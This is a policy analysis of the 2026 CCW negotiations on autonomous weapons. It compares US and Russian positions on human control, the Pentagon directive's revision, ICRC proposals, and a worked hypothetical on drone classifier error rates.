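### "Good faith human judgement and care"

According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the US delegation refused to accept "human control" during a debate on the third part of the rolling text at the expert group's previous session, on 2–6 March 2026. It proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

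*Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US military academy at West Point, reports that US representatives gave the same two reasons in March 2025 and March 2026 for opposing standards such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control". They said that existing humanitarian law does not require such standards and that the standards could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities.

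The US objection to "control" makes military sense for a weapon that has to work under jamming. If control means a permanent radio link, the enemy can make the radar-hunting munition unusable by cutting the link. But most supporters of human control were not asking for a permanent link, so the objection is stronger against a strict reading of "control" than against the rolling text.

"Good faith" would have shifted attention to the commander's state of mind. A commander who honestly believed that no civilians were near the radars could meet that standard even if she could not stop the attack. "Care" is a stricter standard because an honest but reckless commander would fail it, but it still describes how a person behaves and does not require the weapon to have any particular limits.

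The proposal was close to language that the United States and its allies already used. One of the Pentagon's AI principles calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and NATO's principles for military AI use almost the same words, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. But not all American allies avoid the word "control". British defence doctrine, which The Cove also quotes, refers to "meaningful human control" through context-appropriate human involvement.

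According to Varella, many delegations objected that the American phrase would not do enough to protect civilians or uphold international law. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether the safeguards could deal with this century's challenges, not whether a term already appears in humanitarian law. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" and wanted the group to produce something with a real-world effect.

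One delegation at the September session raised another objection, arguing that the text should keep "human control" because courts and investigators need it to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon causes a violation, according to a United Nations transcript. The US answer, in effect, is that the commander remains responsible for the decision to use the weapon. This works well if the commander was careless, but it is harder to apply if she took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what the weapon did.

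Varella, who campaigns for a treaty, links the US refusal to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which would not allow the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons. The US position cannot have come from that dispute, because American representatives had given the same reasons a year earlier.

In September the United States accepted a text that requires "control and human judgment". The US delegate praised the result the following week and said the group had explained why both were necessary to comply with humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript. The changed word order avoided the exact phrase the United States had refused in March, though it is unclear who proposed the change.

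### Why refuse abroad what the Pentagon requires at home?

The State Department has not answered, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that the Pentagon can change its own policy whenever it wants, while an international commitment would give other governments a say.

If the Pentagon wants to send the radar-hunting munition to a war before the fielding review, the directive lets the deputy secretary sign a waiver that day, and no foreign government has to agree. If the United States had joined a binding protocol that required reliable weapons, it would have to show that the munition met the standard, and other parties could dispute this. It could not leave the protocol immediately, because under Article 9 of the CCW a withdrawal takes effect after a year, and a state that is at war when the year ends remains bound until the war is over.

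A government can therefore consider a rule sensible and still not want an obligation to other countries to follow it. It may expect to follow the rule in nearly every case but want to decide on the exceptions itself. It may also doubt that its rivals would comply with an agreement, which would then restrict its own forces more than theirs.

The September report was not binding, but its agreed clauses could have been included in a later treaty, and other states could have cited them as evidence of what humanitarian law already requires. The Pentagon's policy of requiring explainable technology does not concede that the law demands it. This is consistent with the reason US representatives gave in March, although they were talking about human control at the time.

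After the session, at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, the US delegate suggested "voluntary exchanges" in which states would describe how they carry out their legal duties. India made a similar suggestion. Such exchanges would let the Pentagon present its directive as good practice without making it a common standard. Austria warned at the same meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

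The US delegate also said that the group needed more time to work out when and how states should review modified weapons. The directive already answers this in detail. Under it, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or environment can require a new senior review. The United States was evidently willing to discuss such rules in the CCW, so it must have objected to more than the subject matter.

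An internal policy appeals to the Pentagon because it is flexible, but supporters of a treaty see that flexibility as the policy's main weakness. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security problems of autonomous weapons. Other countries cannot enforce the directive or count on the next administration to keep it.

### The revision that Trump ordered in June 2026

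On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule.

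The deadline was 3 September, the day before the expert group's official closing date, so American diplomats were negotiating international rules while their government was rewriting its domestic ones. No official has linked the two, but a government that is rewriting its own rules has a reason to avoid new international commitments.

The memorandum gives conflicting signs of how strict the new version will be. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean shorter reviews or more exemptions. But it also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines all four terms. Reliability means a system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. Controllability means people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The public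 text does not contain the phrase "human judgment", although it says competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

These definitions make it harder to defend the US position in Geneva on the grounds that the technical terms were unclear. Russia had complained that it didn't know what several of the terms in the predictability clause meant. Three months earlier, the White House had defined reliability in a single sentence and made it a requirement for national security AI. The United States could have offered that definition to the group, but it was apparently unwilling to accept reliability as an international requirement.

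The memorandum also makes commanders and heads of agencies responsible for the proper use of AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, note that it places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The directive likewise favors keeping decisions inside the military.

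Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, worried that a rushed revision would weaken the safeguards. In a 12 June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued that less testing could lead autonomous weapons to kill American soldiers, allied troops or civilians. He also feared that an enemy might trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to US forces.

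Congress could make parts of the policy harder to revoke by writing them into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included such provisions in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its operation. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would serve much the same purpose as the traceability dropped from the Geneva text. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions, so support for such safeguards was not limited to Trump's opponents. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would bind only the United States.

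No revised directive had appeared publicly by 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but the 2023 version remains the best guide to US policy. Meanwhile, work on the weapons has continued. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set a target date of 1 October 2027 for a new autonomous warfare command to begin operating.

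## What does Russian policy say about human control over weapons?

Russia accepts the term "human control", which the United States rejected in March 2026. But it does not think other countries should have a say in what the term requires. Its delegate made both points to the Review Conference's preparatory committee in September, the week after the expert group adopted its report.

According to the United Nations transcript, he welcomed the report, hoped that the Review Conference would endorse it, and wanted the group to continue under a new mandate. He said that Russia's position on regulation "remains unchanged". Russia holds that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He argued that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the kinds of harm that humanitarian law aims to prevent. He added that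 human control helps to ensure that armies comply with the law, but that states should decide for themselves on the "specific forms and methods" of control.

In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions*, a 2018 working paper for the expert group, Russia wanted to leave the forms and methods of human control to "the discretion of States." It was still making the same point in June 2026.

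### What it means to let each state choose

In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the Russian Federation (2024) listed ways in which a state can exercise control over an autonomous weapon:

- making the weapon more reliable and tolerant of faults;
- limiting its types of target;
- limiting the duration, area and scale of its operation;
- intervening in time or deactivating it;
- testing it in real operating conditions;
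- letting only trained people operate it;
- supervising the production and disposal of the weapon and its parts.

Several of these measures also appeared in the expert group's rolling text, and Russia had let some of them pass in an earlier report. According to *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), by the campaign organisation Article 36, the group agreed by consensus that states should limit targets, duration, area and scale "where necessary". Russia therefore doesn't object to the measures themselves, but its submission lets each state choose among them, whereas the December rolling text asked states to take a whole set.

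Suppose two armies buy the same radar-hunting munition. The first limits each flight to 40 minutes, confines it to a set area, and keeps a radio link so an operator can call off the attack. The second inspects the munition at the factory, trains the crew, and launches it without any of those limits. Both can say they exercise human control, because the Russian list also includes factory supervision and training. A government that considers the second army reckless has no agreed standard of control to cite. It can still argue that a particular attack violated humanitarian law, but usually only afterwards and without seeing the information the commander had.

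Russia is stricter elsewhere in the same submission. It says a weapon's control system "should provide for intervention" by a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or deactivate it. Taken literally, this goes further than the US directive, under which the Pentagon can approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. But Russia doesn't say whether the upper-level system must include a person, so a computer that automatically recalls a group of drones might be enough. Russia also says that states can ensure control "by means other than direct control".

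There is a reasonable case for some discretion, because a sailor watching an anti-missile gun can intervene in ways that the crew of an underwater drone hundreds of kilometres from its base cannot. In 2018, Russia doubted that anyone could develop criteria for how "significant" human control has to be, and the Pentagon has never defined "appropriate" levels of judgment. But these difficulties could also be a reason for a flexible common standard. The rolling text offered one, "context-appropriate" judgment and control, and Russia rejected it too. In a later submission to the Secretary-General, the Russian Federation (2025) listed the phrase among concepts that it said have "no general relation to law" and only politicize the discussion.

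Russia explained this worry more fully in a June 2026 paper on military AI. It complained that standards for "responsible" use don't settle who decides whether a state is using AI responsibly, or by what criteria (Russian Federation, 2026). It suspected "a certain group of countries" of wanting rules that would constrain "undesirable" countries but leave the group itself free to act. It also opposed "arbitrary international oversight". In its 2025 submission, Russia had named Western states as the promoters of the concept of "responsible" use.

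Russia shares the US legal argument against such standards, but it also fears that its rivals would write them and then judge Russia by them. US representatives did not give this second reason for their opposition.

Even so, Russia joined the consensus on a report that requires "control and human judgment" and specifies how people exercise them. A week later, its delegate again told the other parties that it was up to states to decide the forms of control, so Russia evidently does not think the report took that choice away. Since the report isn't binding, Russia can hold both positions without breaking any obligation.

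### Reliability, ethics and human rights

The Russian papers also help explain the deletions of September 2026. During the last session, Russia said that predictability, traceability and explainability were unclear terms and offered to help define them. But in its 2025 submission it had rejected these three terms and "reliability", saying they had no general relation to law. In June 2026 it called reliability, explainability and traceability "subjective, non-legal in nature". Better definitions might have made the terms clearer, but they would not have answered the objection that the terms don't belong in a legal discussion.

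Russia nevertheless uses some of the same ideas to describe its own approach. Its list of ways to exercise control begins with increased reliability. In an earlier working paper, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia wrote that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area could increase its predictability and so promote compliance with humanitarian law. Pakistan made almost the same argument for the predictability clause in 2026.

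Russia could answer that reliability is a sensible aim for engineers but a poor legal test, because nobody has agreed how reliable a weapon must be. This position is coherent and resembles the American one.

The June paper is also the best available evidence of Russia's part in removing ethics from the report, because accounts of the closed talks did not separate the American role from the Russian one. In that paper, three months before the talks, Russia called it "counterproductive" to bring ethical considerations or human rights law into UN discussions of military AI. Earlier Russian papers had made the weaker claim that humanity, public conscience and human rights could not by themselves justify a ban. The June paper concerned military AI in general, so it doesn't prove that Russia proposed the deletions in Geneva, but they were in line with what it wanted.

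Russia's 2024 submission also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Listing ethical attitudes as a cause of harm is unusual. Russia may have been thinking of a soldier who hates the enemy's religion and fires too readily, but the phrase also covers a soldier whose conscience stops him from firing at people who are running away. The ethics clause that the expert group dropped was meant to protect that kind of hesitation.

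### The claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm

Russia wants the possible benefits of autonomous weapons to count as much as the risks. In November 2024 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons. It explained its vote in *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), published by the Foreign Ministry. Russia objected that the resolution dwelt on "challenges" and "concerns", and argued that autonomous weapons can be much more effective than human operators and make fewer errors.

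The Russian papers give no test results or casualty figures to support this. The 2018 paper's example is that guided bombs and missiles hit their targets more accurately than unguided ones. This is true, but a person usually picks the target of a guided bomb. The comparison shows that machines can steer well, but not whether they can tell a military truck from a civilian one.

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, raises another objection in *No New Rules Needed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, which is that human control lets an operator stop an unlawful attack but does not ensure that he will want to. He notes that Russian operators in Ukraine have deliberately attacked civilians with drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which gives the operators real-time control even under jamming.

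### Who is responsible for an attack

Russia consistently places legal responsibility on people. Under its 2024 submission, the official who assigns a weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible for the result of that order. The official must know enough about how the weapon works, decide whether using it is advisable, and plan how to use it. The 2025 submission adds that control depends on all the information available when someone decides to use force.

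Like the US approach, the Russian approach clearly covers a commander who launches a munition at radars knowing that ambulances use the road beside them. It is harder to apply if she checked carefully and an ambulance arrived unexpectedly.

Russia also says that developers and manufacturers bear responsibility under international law for their decisions. This could matter if the munition attacked the ambulance because its engineers had trained it on bad data. Investigators would then have to trace the mistake to the data.

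Russia accepts that developers can be responsible but resists international commitments that would help establish when they are. In September it asked the expert group to delete a paragraph on investigating incidents, and it opposed requirements for traceability and explainability. Russia can still investigate its own forces and companies, and Mako notes that Russian criminal law punishes violations of humanitarian law, but other states would have to trust its findings.

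### A definition that leaves out existing weapons

Russia has long wanted the expert group to discuss only "fully autonomous" weapons. Its 2024 submission defines such a weapon as an unmanned technical device, other than ordnance, "intended for carrying out combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator".

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, says the Pentagon's definition is the most commonly cited. That definition and the expert group's both depend on whether the machine selects and engages targets by itself, while the Russian definition depends on whether an operator is involved in the mission at all.

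The expert group's definition covers the ship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode. The Russian definition does not, because a sailor switches the gun on, watches it and can stop it, which counts as some involvement by an operator.

The radar-hunting munition could fall outside Russia's definition for two reasons. A person chooses its search area and launches it, which might count as human involvement. It might also count as ordnance, which the definition excludes, since the Russian-language version of the working paper *Potential Opportunities and Limitations of Military Uses of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019) uses a word that means "munitions". Russia doesn't say in its papers how it would classify a munition that flies around looking for its own target.

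In the same 2019 paper, Russia opposed discussing drones under this heading because it considers them highly automated rather than autonomous. It had explained why it wanted a narrow definition in 2018, when it warned that a definition based on identifying targets and ordering strikes would cover "the already available highly automated war systems". Russia wants to keep those systems free of new restrictions because it believes automation makes them more accurate and selective.

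With a narrow definition, a treaty could contain strict rules and still change very little. For example, a protocol might require every autonomous weapon to have a time limit and an off switch. Under the expert group's definition, an army would have to check its loitering munitions and defensive guns against these rules. Under the Russian definition, it could reply that the protocol doesn't apply because an operator is involved in each of them. A manufacturer could exempt a new weapon by giving an operator a minor task, such as pressing a button to start each patrol.

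It is unclear which weapons, if any, the Russian definition would cover. In 2018, Russia said that no such weapons were in operation and that even an advanced autonomous system cannot function "without a human behind it". If setting a weapon's mission counts as human involvement, no weapon could meet the definition.

A rule that covers only future weapons can still be useful, as the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers shows. As Russia points out, a broad definition also includes defensive weapons that few governments want to ban. But the rolling text's two-tier approach could cover a ship's gun without prohibiting it.

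The Russian Defence Ministry has used a much broader definition. According to the 2018 paper, its working definition of an autonomous weapon system included unmanned equipment, other than munitions, that operates under remote control, autonomously, or in a combination of the two. A remotely driven combat robot would therefore have counted as an autonomous weapon under the ministry's definition but not under the one Russia wanted in Geneva.

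Russia did not get its definition into the September 2026 report. It had insisted for years that functions alone should not define autonomous weapons, so letting the group's definition pass was a real concession, although the report is not binding.

### Weapons reviews and the 2022 concept

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Russia is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, although the Pentagon requires legal reviews of weapons under its own rules.

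Russia says it carries out these reviews. In the 2019 paper, it described a nationwide system for checking weapons at every stage of development and while they are in service. The checks cover a weapon's functions, performance, environmental impact and compliance with Article 36. Russia didn't name the bodies that do the checking, explain how they decide, or give an example of a weapon they had rejected or changed.

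Russia points out in its 2024 submission that Article 36 doesn't prescribe how to conduct a weapons review or require states to share the results. It considers a universal mandatory procedure unnecessary, but would accept voluntary exchanges of good practice as long as they respect national security and trade secrets. The US delegate also proposed voluntary exchanges in September 2026.

The closest Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's directive is probably the "Concept of Activities of the Armed Forces" on developing and using weapons with AI. In its 2025 submission, Russia said it had adopted the document in 2022 but did not describe what it requires. Mako describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability but does not quote any of its provisions.

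These accounts establish that the concept exists, but they don't show whether a Russian general needs permission to field a weapon that chooses its own targets, how much testing such a weapon must pass, or whether commanders can ignore the rules in an emergency. They also don't show whether Russian forces follow the concept in Ukraine.

*Russian military debates AI development and use*, from the Irish think tank Azure Forum, reports that researchers at the Defence Ministry see setting goals as a human task for now, but think armies could transfer more "human" functions to AI as the technology develops. These are opinions in a professional debate, and commanders don't have to follow them.

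### How the two policies compare

The table compares the Pentagon's 2023 directive with Russia's statements and papers.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Human control, with some means of intervention but no fixed form or level |
| Who sets it | The Pentagon, for its own forces | Each state, for its own forces |
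| Weapons covered | Weapons that select and engage targets themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons | In the definition Russia proposed for Geneva, only fully autonomous systems other than munitions |
| Published procedure | The directive names the approving officials, the stages of review and the criteria | Russia's UN papers mention nationwide checks and the 2022 concept, but not the officials or criteria |
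| Legal force | Internal policy that the Pentagon can change; it can also waive the senior review | The UN papers state a position and bind nobody; they don't explain the concept's legal status |

Both governments decide for themselves how much human involvement is enough for the weapons they want to use. The Pentagon has published far more specific requirements than Russia has, although Russia's use of the word "control" might suggest a stricter policy.

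Outsiders can't confirm from either government's published rules that a particular autonomous weapon passed its review. But because the Pentagon has published its rules, a senator can object when the president orders a revision, and a campaign group can compare the new version with the old one. If the Russian Defence Ministry revised its 2022 concept, foreign governments might not find out.

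## Does existing law already cover these weapons, as both governments say?

International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, as the expert group agreed in 2019. The ICRC agrees with Washington and Moscow on this point. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's legal team on warfare, said the law covers all weapons, "those of yesterday, those of today, and those of tomorrow" (Gault, 2026, *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*).

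The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough and that states should apply it. The ICRC and other supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules are too general for a weapon that selects its own targets.

### The case for relying on existing law

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out some of the most detailed duties. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. These duties apply however the weapon works, so an officer who sends an autonomous drone to attack a crowded market breaks the same rules as one who shells it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts that the basic duties bind it.

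Weapons reviews under Article 36 of the same protocol should catch problems earlier. Reviewers assess whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances", so they can attach conditions to its use. For example, they might approve a loitering munition for use against warships at sea but prohibit its use over towns.

People and governments remain responsible for attacks even when the weapons are controlled by software. Prosecutors can charge a commander who deliberately or recklessly attacked civilians, and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

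The US delegate set out the argument at length on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that control and human judgment are part of complying with humanitarian law and should not become separate legal rules. He also said that militaries have built automatic forms of control into weapons for decades. An example would be a torpedo that shuts down if it turns back towards the submarine that fired it.

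He also objected to a draft sentence that allowed indirect control only if people had determined that the attack would comply with the law. He thought the law required people to make certain judgments in good faith, using the information they have at the time. He did not think it required a specific finding of compliance, which he said was not always possible in practice.

Türkiye made a related point about customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Such a rule exists only if states consistently act a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Türkiye argued that state practice on autonomous weapons is still forming, so human control cannot yet be a customary rule, though it supported human control as a policy. The US delegate welcomed this and called it an important starting point.

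Several other governments shared parts of the argument. Czechia did not want control and judgment to become an independent legal standard, and saw the draft's practical measures as useful examples. South Korea, India and Canada also rejected the idea that every measure must apply every time.

India and Singapore gave practical reasons against declaring an off switch legally necessary in every case. India pointed out that an army cannot always deactivate an autonomous weapon in time. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. If states did declare an off switch necessary in every case, a ship's crew could break the law by defending itself against missiles over an empty sea.

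New restrictions might also discourage useful technology. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, the US delegation said one of the main challenges was how to use the technology for humanitarian benefit. A munition that recognises a school bus and turns away would be better for civilians than an unguided shell.

Russia's version of the legal argument is weaker in one respect. On 1 September it objected to treating the predicted consequences of an attack as a mandatory part of human judgment, and asked who would decide whether a prediction had been correct. But the law on proportionality already depends on predictions. The United Kingdom noted that afternoon that Article 57 requires judgments about expected effects, and Russia is a party to the protocol that contains it. The US proposal kept a reference to anticipated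 effects, while Russia's alternative wording would have kept only the general duty to comply with humanitarian law.

### Kozyulin's account of the deletions

In October, Vadim Kozyulin, chief researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry, gave a legal explanation for the September changes. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that the two countries had been trying to correct the document by removing value judgments and bringing it into line with existing humanitarian law (*Раскрыта неожиданная схожесть позиций России и США в военном ИИ*, 2026, "Unexpected similarity between Russian and US positions on military AI revealed"). He said some of the experts involved had diluted the text with provisions on human rights and ethical principles.

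He added that Moscow and Washington both regard states as the main regulators of the technology. He said the people who wrote existing law "were very smart and foresaw everything", and that it already holds individuals responsible for war crimes, including those committed with AI.

Kozyulin works for a Russian government institution but was speaking as a political scientist, so his explanation is not an official one. It fits much of the public record. On 1 September both delegations opposed a reference to international law in general, which could have brought in human rights law. Russia also asked the group to cut everything after the words "chain of command and control" from one clause. According to Italy, that text covered ethical considerations and a legal assessment of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

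That request, like Russia's June paper, suggests that Russia wanted the ethics clause removed. The chair didn't grant the request at first. When he presented his revised draft on 3 September, he said that some delegations saw the beginning of the clause as its main point. He split the clause in two and kept the second half because many others considered it essential, according to the United Nations transcript. The reference to ethics disappeared later, during the closed talks.

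Kozyulin's account is less convincing on human rights. Human rights treaties are binding law, and both the United States and Russia have joined the main treaty on civil and political rights. According to the United Nations transcript, the US delegate had cited that treaty on 31 August to support the term "human beings" in the definition. A government can reasonably argue that the CCW is the wrong forum for applying human rights law, but that would not make the treaties less binding. Portugal and Brazil replied that humanitarian law is not the only law that applies in armed conflict.

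He has a better case on ethics, because an ethical principle is not automatically a legal one. The Holy See, a party to the CCW, gave the opposing view on 31 August. It said that concerns about autonomous weapons are much broader than compliance with humanitarian law, and that moral judgment involves conscience and cannot be reduced to calculation.

Predictability, reliability and traceability do not fit Kozyulin's description very well, because they are properties of a machine that engineers can test. Deciding how reliable a weapon must be does take a value judgment, but so does the existing rule on proportionality, under which a commander must decide whether civilian harm would be "excessive". And if the states that wrote humanitarian law had foreseen everything, they would not have needed Article 36, which requires states to review weapons that did not exist when it was written.

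### The reply that general duties leave too much open

The ICRC partly agrees with the United States. On 1 September its delegate said that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC considers this part of existing law because the current rules already require users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

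Existing law doesn't specify how much a user must know before launching an autonomous weapon, or how tightly they must limit it. A commander who launches one for six hours must take "feasible" precautions, but the law doesn't specify whether six hours is too long or how often the weapon may be wrong.

Ireland and Germany both wanted a stronger text but disagreed about what existing law requires. Ireland warned that a judgment made once, before activation, becomes "progressively less meaningful" as the weapon keeps operating. It wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Germany liked most of Ireland's wording but thought that "throughout the operation" could imply constant control, which humanitarian law does not require.

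Ireland also argued that the CCW exists because the general principles need more detail when new weapons appear. This is a more direct answer to the US point about legal status than the claim that human control is already law. In March, Pakistan similarly judged safeguards by whether they could meet present challenges, and the ICRC said the text should clarify how existing rules apply and add specific measures, as Varella reports.

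The United States evidently accepts that the existing rules need explanation, but it objects when an explanation becomes a standard that every state must meet. Its *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, called work on understanding how humanitarian law applies "critical". Six years later, the week after the group adopted its report, the US delegate said that this question needed "further elaboration", according to the United Nations transcript.

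Weapons reviews have a similar weakness. Stop Killer Robots (2026) called them a legal obligation in March, but Türkiye and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I, and Türkiye refused to accept language taken from the protocol's Article 36, which requires such reviews. A state that carries out reviews judges its own weapons, and a review may become outdated when a software update changes how a weapon recognises targets. France listed reviews of modified systems among the subjects the September report had left open.

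Realistic tests matter for the same reason. A reviewer who sees only results from a controlled test range cannot judge how a weapon will behave in combat. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), the transcript of a session on 2 September, Mexico argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat because the systems have limitations and may be biased.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit and restrict

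The ICRC, which does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, argues in an August advocacy paper (ICRC, 2026) that new rules would prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones. It argues that the rules would also help manufacturers, who could avoid costly redesigns and legal risks if they knew the limits in advance.

In its August working paper for the expert group, the ICRC wanted to keep the draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It linked this ban to the clause on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and argued that the two together put into practice the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks.

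It also proposed two additions. The first would prohibit developing or using weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as any other weapon whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the CCW's protocol on mines.

Humanitarian law already forbids armies to attack wounded or surrendering soldiers or to refuse to take prisoners. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of violating these rules. A sensor may detect a man with a rifle but is much less likely to detect that he is trying to surrender. The ICRC is asking states to ban a whole class of weapons because it expects their use to break existing law too often. A government that expects the sensors to improve could reject the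 ban for that reason.

The second addition would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location, so their status can change more easily than a tank's. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning can be a lawful target, but by noon it may be full of commuters. A judgment that was correct when a weapon was launched against buses could therefore be wrong by the time it strikes. The December rolling text had contained this limit, according to the ICRC, but the July draft did not.

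The ICRC describes such rules as "additional and complementary to existing IHL", so it doesn't claim that the law already contains them. In its legal position paper, the ICRC supports adding them now because it sees a trend towards looser limits on where armies use autonomous weapons and against which targets, and it fears that this will erode the existing restrictions.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) makes a similar concession. It says that the draft's prohibitions largely repeat humanitarian law and asks for more specific ones. The United States and Russia are therefore right that some of the proposed rules would be new, but the ICRC and Human Rights Watch see that as a reason to adopt them.

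### An invented example: the drone over the town road

In a hypothetical case, an army has a drone that searches for military trucks and attacks them without further human approval. Its classifier, the software that sorts vehicles into types, detects 95% of military trucks but also mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military trucks. Over one afternoon, 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles use the road through a town.

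The classifier correctly flags 9.5 of the military trucks on average (95% of 10). It also flags 20 civilian vehicles (2% of 1,000). The share of correct alerts is therefore:

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 20) = 0.32

Only about a third of the alerts are right, even though the software detects 95% of military trucks. Civilian vehicles are so common on this road that a small error rate produces more false alerts than there are military trucks. On a front-line road with 10 military trucks and 10 civilian vehicles, 98% of the same software's alerts would be right.

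In the last two rows of the table, a person checks each alert before the drone attacks and is assumed never to reject a real military truck.

| Situation | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town road, no review | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| Front-line road, no review | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Town road, reviewer rejects nine in ten false alerts | 9.5 | 2 | 83% |
| Town road, reviewer rejects half of the false alerts | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

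A commander who knows these numbers cannot lawfully launch the drone over the town road without review. She would expect about two-thirds of its attacks to hit civilian vehicles, so she would not be meaningfully distinguishing between military and civilian targets. Existing law is clear on this without a new clause. It also allows her to use the same drone on the front-line road if the expected civilian harm is not excessive and she takes feasible precautions.

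But she may not know the numbers. The manual might give the 95% and leave out the 2%, because the army tested the drone only on front-line roads, where false alerts were rare. Her legal duty depends on the information reasonably available to her, so she should ask about errors and find out how much civilian traffic the road carries. If nobody measured the error rate in towns, she may do everything feasible and still launch a weapon that kills mostly civilians. A good weapons review would have found the problem, but Article 36 doesn't specify what tests a review must include.

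A clause on reliability would have made the state that builds and fields the drone responsible for showing that its targeting functions were reliable. The army would have had to measure false alerts as well as detections, in the places where it intended to use the weapon. The July draft required only "adequate" reliability and set no figure, so governments could still have argued about whether 83% was good enough, but they would have had measurements to argue from.

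If the drone had destroyed a baker's van, traceability records would have helped investigators learn whether the software had mistaken the van for a truck or the commander had entered the wrong search area. Existing law already lets them hold people responsible, but without those records they might not find out who was at fault.

Human review would have made the largest difference on the town road, at least in the strong form that the *Washington Post*'s sources described. A careful reviewer cuts the number of civilian vehicles attacked from 20 to 2, while a tired one cuts it only to 10. Gault quotes Gisel warning that people tend to trust automated systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers often are. A rule that only required somebody to press a button could therefore achieve very little.

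The ICRC's limit to military objectives by nature would not solve this problem. A military truck may well meet that test, but the software would still misclassify civilian vehicles as military. A cap of three engagements would reduce the average number of civilian vehicles hit from 20 to about two, without making the drone more accurate.

### The precedent of blinding lasers

The CCW's parties faced a similar question in the late twentieth century, when armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. Humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about what this meant for lasers. US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that using lasers against soldiers would be lawful, because the injury was no worse than what other legal weapons inflicted. Critics thought blinding a person for life was plainly excessive.

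States settled the matter in October 1995 by adopting a protocol specifically on blinding lasers. Article 1 prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Article 2 requires states to take feasible precautions, including training, against blinding people with other military lasers, such as range finders. The rolling text similarly bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest.

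Russia joined this protocol in 1999 and the United States in 2009. Both have therefore accepted that a specific ban can be useful even when general law applies. The ban was also largely preventive, and Russia rejected preventive restrictions on autonomous weapons in September 2026.

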